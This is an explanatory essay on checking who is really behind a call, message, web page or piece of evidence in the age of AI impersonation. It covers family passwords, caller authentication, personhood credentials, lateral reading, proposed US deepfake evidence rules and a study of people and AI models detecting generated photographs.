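The standard official advice is to call back. The FBI's *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024) tells people to hang up, look up the organisation's contact details and ring it directly. This takes a few minutes, and it defeats both a cloned voice and a faked caller ID because an outgoing call goes to whoever really holds the number.

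A callback fails if the fraudster supplies the number. The FBI (2025) therefore advises people to find the number independently, but a search can also lead to a fraudster. In July 2026 the FBI warned of scammers who pose as staff of its own complaint centre and build copies of the centre's website. A number already saved in a phone is safer. Under time pressure, the usual problem is that the caller forbids the victim to hang up. The relative may also be in class or on a flight and not answer, which can seem to confirm the story. A second person can help by making the call from another phone.

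A family password stops someone who has copied a relative's voice but doesn't know the word. It also works when the relative really is calling from a borrowed phone, while calling back their usual number may not. A password is easy to set up, but everyone has to remember it and keep it secret. James Scobey, a security executive quoted by CBS News, advises against street names and anything else available online, and considers a phrase of at least four words safer.

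The password's main weakness is that a frightened person may not ask for it. Jennifer DeStefano, who received a call imitating her 15-year-old daughter's voice, told a Senate subcommittee that people almost never stop a desperate relative to check who they are, according to Scientific American's *Defend Yourself against AI Impostor Scams with a Safe Word*. The National Cybersecurity Alliance suggests practising its use, perhaps as a regular game. Practice won't help much in a supposed kidnapping. A real kidnapper might also refuse to let the victim speak, so a missing password is weak evidence of fraud, and reaching the relative directly is a better test.

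A company can require two people to approve any large payment or change of bank details. This protects it when one employee is deceived, though it takes a second person's time and causes some delay. If each approver would accept one fake request in ten and they checked separately, only one in a hundred would get through. If the second approver simply trusts the first, one in ten still gets through. A fraudster posing as a director will therefore demand speed and secrecy to discourage a separate check.

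Several people on the same video call don't count as separate checks. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call in which all the other participants were deepfakes.

There is little evidence on how many people follow this advice. In a survey by AARP (2026), 82% of US adults recognised a request to settle an urgent financial matter with gift cards as a common scam, but this measures what people know when they are calm. The same survey found that 85% lock their devices with a passcode, face or fingerprint. However, a phone prompts its user to unlock it every time, while a parent has to remember to ask for the family password.

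Some of the official advice may also undermine the rest. In its 2024 notice, the FBI recommends the callback and the secret word, but it also tells people to look for distorted hands and listen closely to a caller's tone. Its 2025 notice still mentions hands. Someone who skips the callback because the voice sounds right would have been safer without the tip about tone.

### What a phone network can confirm

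Telephone companies can do part of the checking automatically. Under STIR/SHAKEN, a framework used in the United States, the caller's phone company signs a statement about the number, and the recipient's company checks the signature. The strongest form of the statement means the caller's company knows its customer and the customer may use that number.

This makes it harder to display somebody else's number, but as *BVI* (2026) points out, the signature authenticates only the number, not the organisation a caller claims to represent. A fraudster who rents a number in the ordinary way can get a valid signature. *CallShield* (2026) adds that the framework depends on internet telephony, so it often doesn't work on older networks or between networks. The framework would have done little to help Del Mastro, who already knew she didn't recognise the number.

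In Australia, organisations register the names they send text messages under, and phone companies must replace any unregistered name with "Unverified". Voice calls have no equivalent, though *BVI* argues that they need one more than texts do, because a caller, unlike a text message, can improvise.

*CallShield* proposes that people who know each other exchange a secret key in advance. During a call, the caller's phone uses the key to compute a code and sends it as sound over the ordinary line, and the other phone verifies it. This would automate the family password, so nobody would have to remember to ask for it. However, the check would identify the phone rather than the speaker, so it would accept a thief calling from a stolen phone and reject a family member calling from a borrowed one.

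Checking that a live human is speaking doesn't solve this problem. *Ultrasound Watermark* (2026) notes that an attacker can pass such a test by talking into the phone while feeding synthetic speech into the call. The paper proposes tying the sound to the movements of the caller's mouth instead.

### Proving that someone is a person

People online often want to know whether a stranger is a real person. Zoom and Tinder let users submit biometric proof, such as an eye scan, that a real person is behind a profile, according to Scientific American's *How to spot an AI-generated face, according to science*. Such a check can reveal a lot about the user, so researchers have looked for a way to prove that someone is real while revealing less about them.

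*Personhood credentials* (2024), by Steven Adler and colleagues, describes a credential that shows its holder is a real person. An issuer, such as a government, gives a credential to an applicant after checking that they are a real person and have not already received one from it. A website can later ask for evidence that a user holds a credential, without learning the user's name. The limit of one per person is as important as the proof of being human, because it makes fake accounts hard to create in large numbers. If a dating service allowed three accounts per credential, someone who wanted 9,000 fake profiles would need the credentials of 3,000 people.

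A credential can't show that its holder is honest, that a profile picture is genuine, or that the holder writes his own messages. The man who rang Del Mastro was presumably a real person and could have qualified for a credential. Credentials protect much better against thousands of invented people than against one determined liar.

Developers have built several systems of this kind. *Personhood Credentials* (2025), a design study, describes Idena, which gives its users a kind of Turing test. That seems a fragile way to verify that someone is human now that chatbots can pass some Turing tests. Other systems scan the iris, whose pattern differs from person to person. The best known is World ID, launched in 2023 by a company that OpenAI's Sam Altman co-founded. It relies on zero-knowledge proofs, a mathematical method that lets someone show she holds a valid credential without revealing which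 one.

The main privacy objection concerns enrolment. People can change a leaked password but not a leaked iris pattern. Spain's data protection authority ordered the company to stop collecting such data there in March 2024. Defenders reply that the issuer needn't keep the scan and that zero-knowledge proofs prevent websites from tracking anyone. The argument about tracking is strong, but users must still trust the issuer not to keep the scan.

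Identity checks can also exclude people. *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026) reports that blind and low-vision people in the United States found visual biometrics inaccessible, and that several relied on the telephone to deal with the Social Security Administration. One participant pointed out that voice may be the channel most exposed to AI impersonation. Having several issuers with different methods, including in-person checks, would help, but it would also weaken the limit on fake accounts. If the dating service accepted credentials from five issuers, each person could open 15 accounts, so 600 people could open all 9,000 profiles.

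### Looking up who is behind a page

Readers can check the source of a web page by leaving the page and looking up what others say about whoever runs it. In *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (2019), Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew watched 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates assess unfamiliar websites. The historians and students tended to stay on the page, where official-looking logos and web addresses often misled them. The fact-checkers soon opened new tabs to search for information about the site, and they reached better conclusions in less time.

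Teenagers can learn this method in school. Wineburg and colleagues tested it with 499 high-school students in *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (2022). Students whose teachers gave six 50-minute lessons became better at judging online sources than students in ordinary classes. The tests can't show whether the students kept using the method on their own phones, when they weren't being marked.

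Searching can also backfire. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (2024), Kevin Aslett and colleagues found in five experiments that people who searched for information about false news stories became more likely to believe them. The effect was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality sites. Searching for a false headline may return mostly copies of the same story, so it is probably better to search for the publisher than for the claim. AI-written text could make the problem worse by filling search results with more copies.

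Readers can rely on an outlet's reputation instead of repeating this search every time, and ordinary people judge reputations fairly well. Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2019) asked about 1,000 Americans how much they trusted 60 news sites. When the researchers gave Democrats and Republicans equal weight, the average ratings correlated at 0.90 with those of professional fact-checkers. However, participants tended to distrust sites they hadn't heard of, which is safe for readers but puts good new outlets at a disadvantage.

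### Evidence in court

Courts had ways to deal with forged documents and edited photographs long before AI. Someone who offers a recording as evidence has to support the claim that it is genuine, often with a witness who was there or who recognises what it shows. The police may also produce a chain of custody, a record of everyone who has held an item since it was collected. The other side can then cross-examine these people. Scots law goes further and requires evidence from a second independent source for every crucial fact in a criminal case, according to *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026).

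In October 2026, the Iowa Supreme Court upheld a man's conviction even though the history of the video evidence was missing, as Brown (2026) explains in *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed*. A woman had received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept, and police never recovered the device that made it. The defendant argued that the video might be a deepfake, but his lawyer offered only general examples of deepfake technology, while the woman had recognised her bedroom, her clothing, her body and a distinctive tattoo on the defendant's hand.

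Her testimony was still about how the video looked, so a forger with photographs of the room and the tattoo could in principle have fooled her. But very few people would have had those photographs, so her recognition was good evidence.

The Canadian Judicial Council similarly advises judges not to accept a claim of fakery merely because the technology exists, but also not to dismiss it without consideration, according to Lee (2026) in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), which concerns the International Criminal Court, accepts that courts already have suitable tools. It warns that these tools will come under more strain because a lawyer can now suggest that almost any image is a deepfake.

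#### Proposed rules in the United States

US federal courts set a low bar for authenticity. Under Rule 901(a), a party needs only enough evidence for a jury to be able to find that an item is genuine. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to the federal rules, has drafted a stricter procedure for alleged deepfakes, Rule 901(c). It has two steps:

1. The party challenging the item must present enough evidence to support a finding that someone fabricated it with generative AI. A bare claim isn't enough.
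2. The party offering the item must then persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. A witness who recognises it won't ordinarily be enough, because she might sincerely mistake a deepfake for the real thing.

The committee has also drafted Rule 707, which covers output that everyone agrees came from AI, such as a program's comparison of two paintings. A party who offers such output without an expert witness would have to show that it meets the reliability standard for expert testimony.

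Neither draft is in force. In May 2026 the committee postponed Rule 707 for further study and decided that deepfakes didn't yet justify changing Rule 901, but it kept the draft of 901(c) ready in case they later do. The committee heard from technology experts in October, and by November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the AI project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

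One reason for waiting is that few federal judges have seen a recording or photograph challenged as a deepfake. According to Brinsa's *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (2026), only 15 of the 931 who answered a survey in early 2026 reported such a challenge. The survey doesn't cover fakes that nobody questioned. Brinsa describes a Texas case in which an informant gave the government fabricated recordings that led to an indictment. The fabrication became public only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Nobody has established whether AI made the recordings.

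A harder question is how much a challenger should have to show at the first step. The committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, has suggested eight kinds of supporting fact, including inconsistent timestamps, a missing original file and gaps in the chain of custody. Brinsa notes that a person could see or hear at most two of the eight in the recording. Most of the rest concern the recording's history. The party offering the recording may control the records of that history, so a challenger could fail because only the other side has them.

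The law professors Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier propose an easier first step, a "specific, articulable basis" for suspicion. They had 1,783 adults, including judges and lawyers, classify 28 images, videos, audio clips and texts, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026). Participants did slightly worse than chance overall, and legal training gave no advantage. This is a good reason not to let a case depend on how a recording looks to a judge, though 28 items are too few to show how people would do with recordings in general. An easier first step would also make it easier to delay a trial by attacking genuine evidence.

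#### People and AI models judging photographs

In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) studied the kind of photograph people submit in small disputes, such as a picture of a dented car, a spoiled meal or a receipt. They collected 200 real photographs and had six image generators each make a counterpart to every one, keeping even the unconvincing results. Each of 136 people without forensic training judged ten real and ten artificial images. Four general-purpose AI models judged all 1,400 images.

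People were right 64.8% of the time when they gave a definite answer. The table shows how often people and models recognised each generator's images. The d′ values are calculated from the 35.8% rate at which people wrongly rejected real photographs.

| Generator | Caught by people | People's d′ | Caught by the models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-Plus | 93.0% | 1.84 | 97.6% |
| Hunyuan-Image-3.0 | 83.1% | 1.32 | 86.4% |
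| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image | 62.4% | 0.68 | 40.3% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 52.5% | 0.43 | 14.8% |
| Flux-2-Max | 51.0% | 0.39 | 19.8% |
| Gemini-3-Pro-Image | 48.5% | 0.33 | 5.9% |

Tan and colleagues describe the results for the last two generators as indistinguishable from chance, but the d′ values suggest that people could still tell real from AI-generated material slightly, though far too poorly to judge any single case.

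In 800 judgments, the models never classified a real photograph as artificial. A flag from one of them would therefore be strong evidence that an image is artificial, at least for photographs like these, which came from public sources and may have been in the models' training data. The absence of a flag is very weak evidence that an image is real. If 10% of the images in some kind of dispute came from Gemini-3-Pro-Image, an image that an average model classified as real would still have a 9.5% chance of being one of them. The models date from late 2025, and newer ones may do better, as some did with portraits.

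Asking several models helps less than one might expect because they often miss the same images. All four missed the same 38.8% of the artificial images, compared with about 10% if their errors had been independent. People's errors overlapped less with the models', partly because people considered whether a scene made sense. One participant rejected a picture of burnt toast with fresh tomatoes because nobody would serve them together, while all four models accepted it. On 15.2% of the images, however, most people and most models were wrong.

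People also rejected 51.3% of the real receipts, often because of creases and crooked text, which are normal on thermal paper.

Participants saw none of the testimony, case files or custody records that a court would have, so the results show how little a photograph can prove by itself but don't measure how often courts are fooled. The results apply more directly to online refund claims, where a photograph and a short message may be the only evidence.

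### Who has to do the checking

A parent on the phone has to check the source alone and within minutes, while a court can order a party to produce a file, pay an expert and adjourn for a month. In *Essential, Yet Overlooked*, one participant said that older people she knew had received fake emergency calls, including a neighbour who lost $15,000. Her family responded by agreeing on code words, without help from any institution. That option isn't available to someone who lives alone and has no close relatives.

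Individuals should arguably do some of the checking, because only the family knows its password and only the daughter's friends know where she is. But many checks are easier for an institution. A phone company can label an unregistered sender for millions of people at once, and a bank can notice that a customer has never paid a recipient before, without judging anyone's voice.

Institutions have more reason to do this if they share the losses. In October 2024 the UK began requiring banks and other payment firms to reimburse most victims of bank-transfer scams, up to £85,000 per claim, with the sender's and the recipient's firms each paying half. A bank that may have to refund a payment has reason to hold it for an hour and ring the customer. But it will also delay some honest payments, and customers who expect a refund may take less care.
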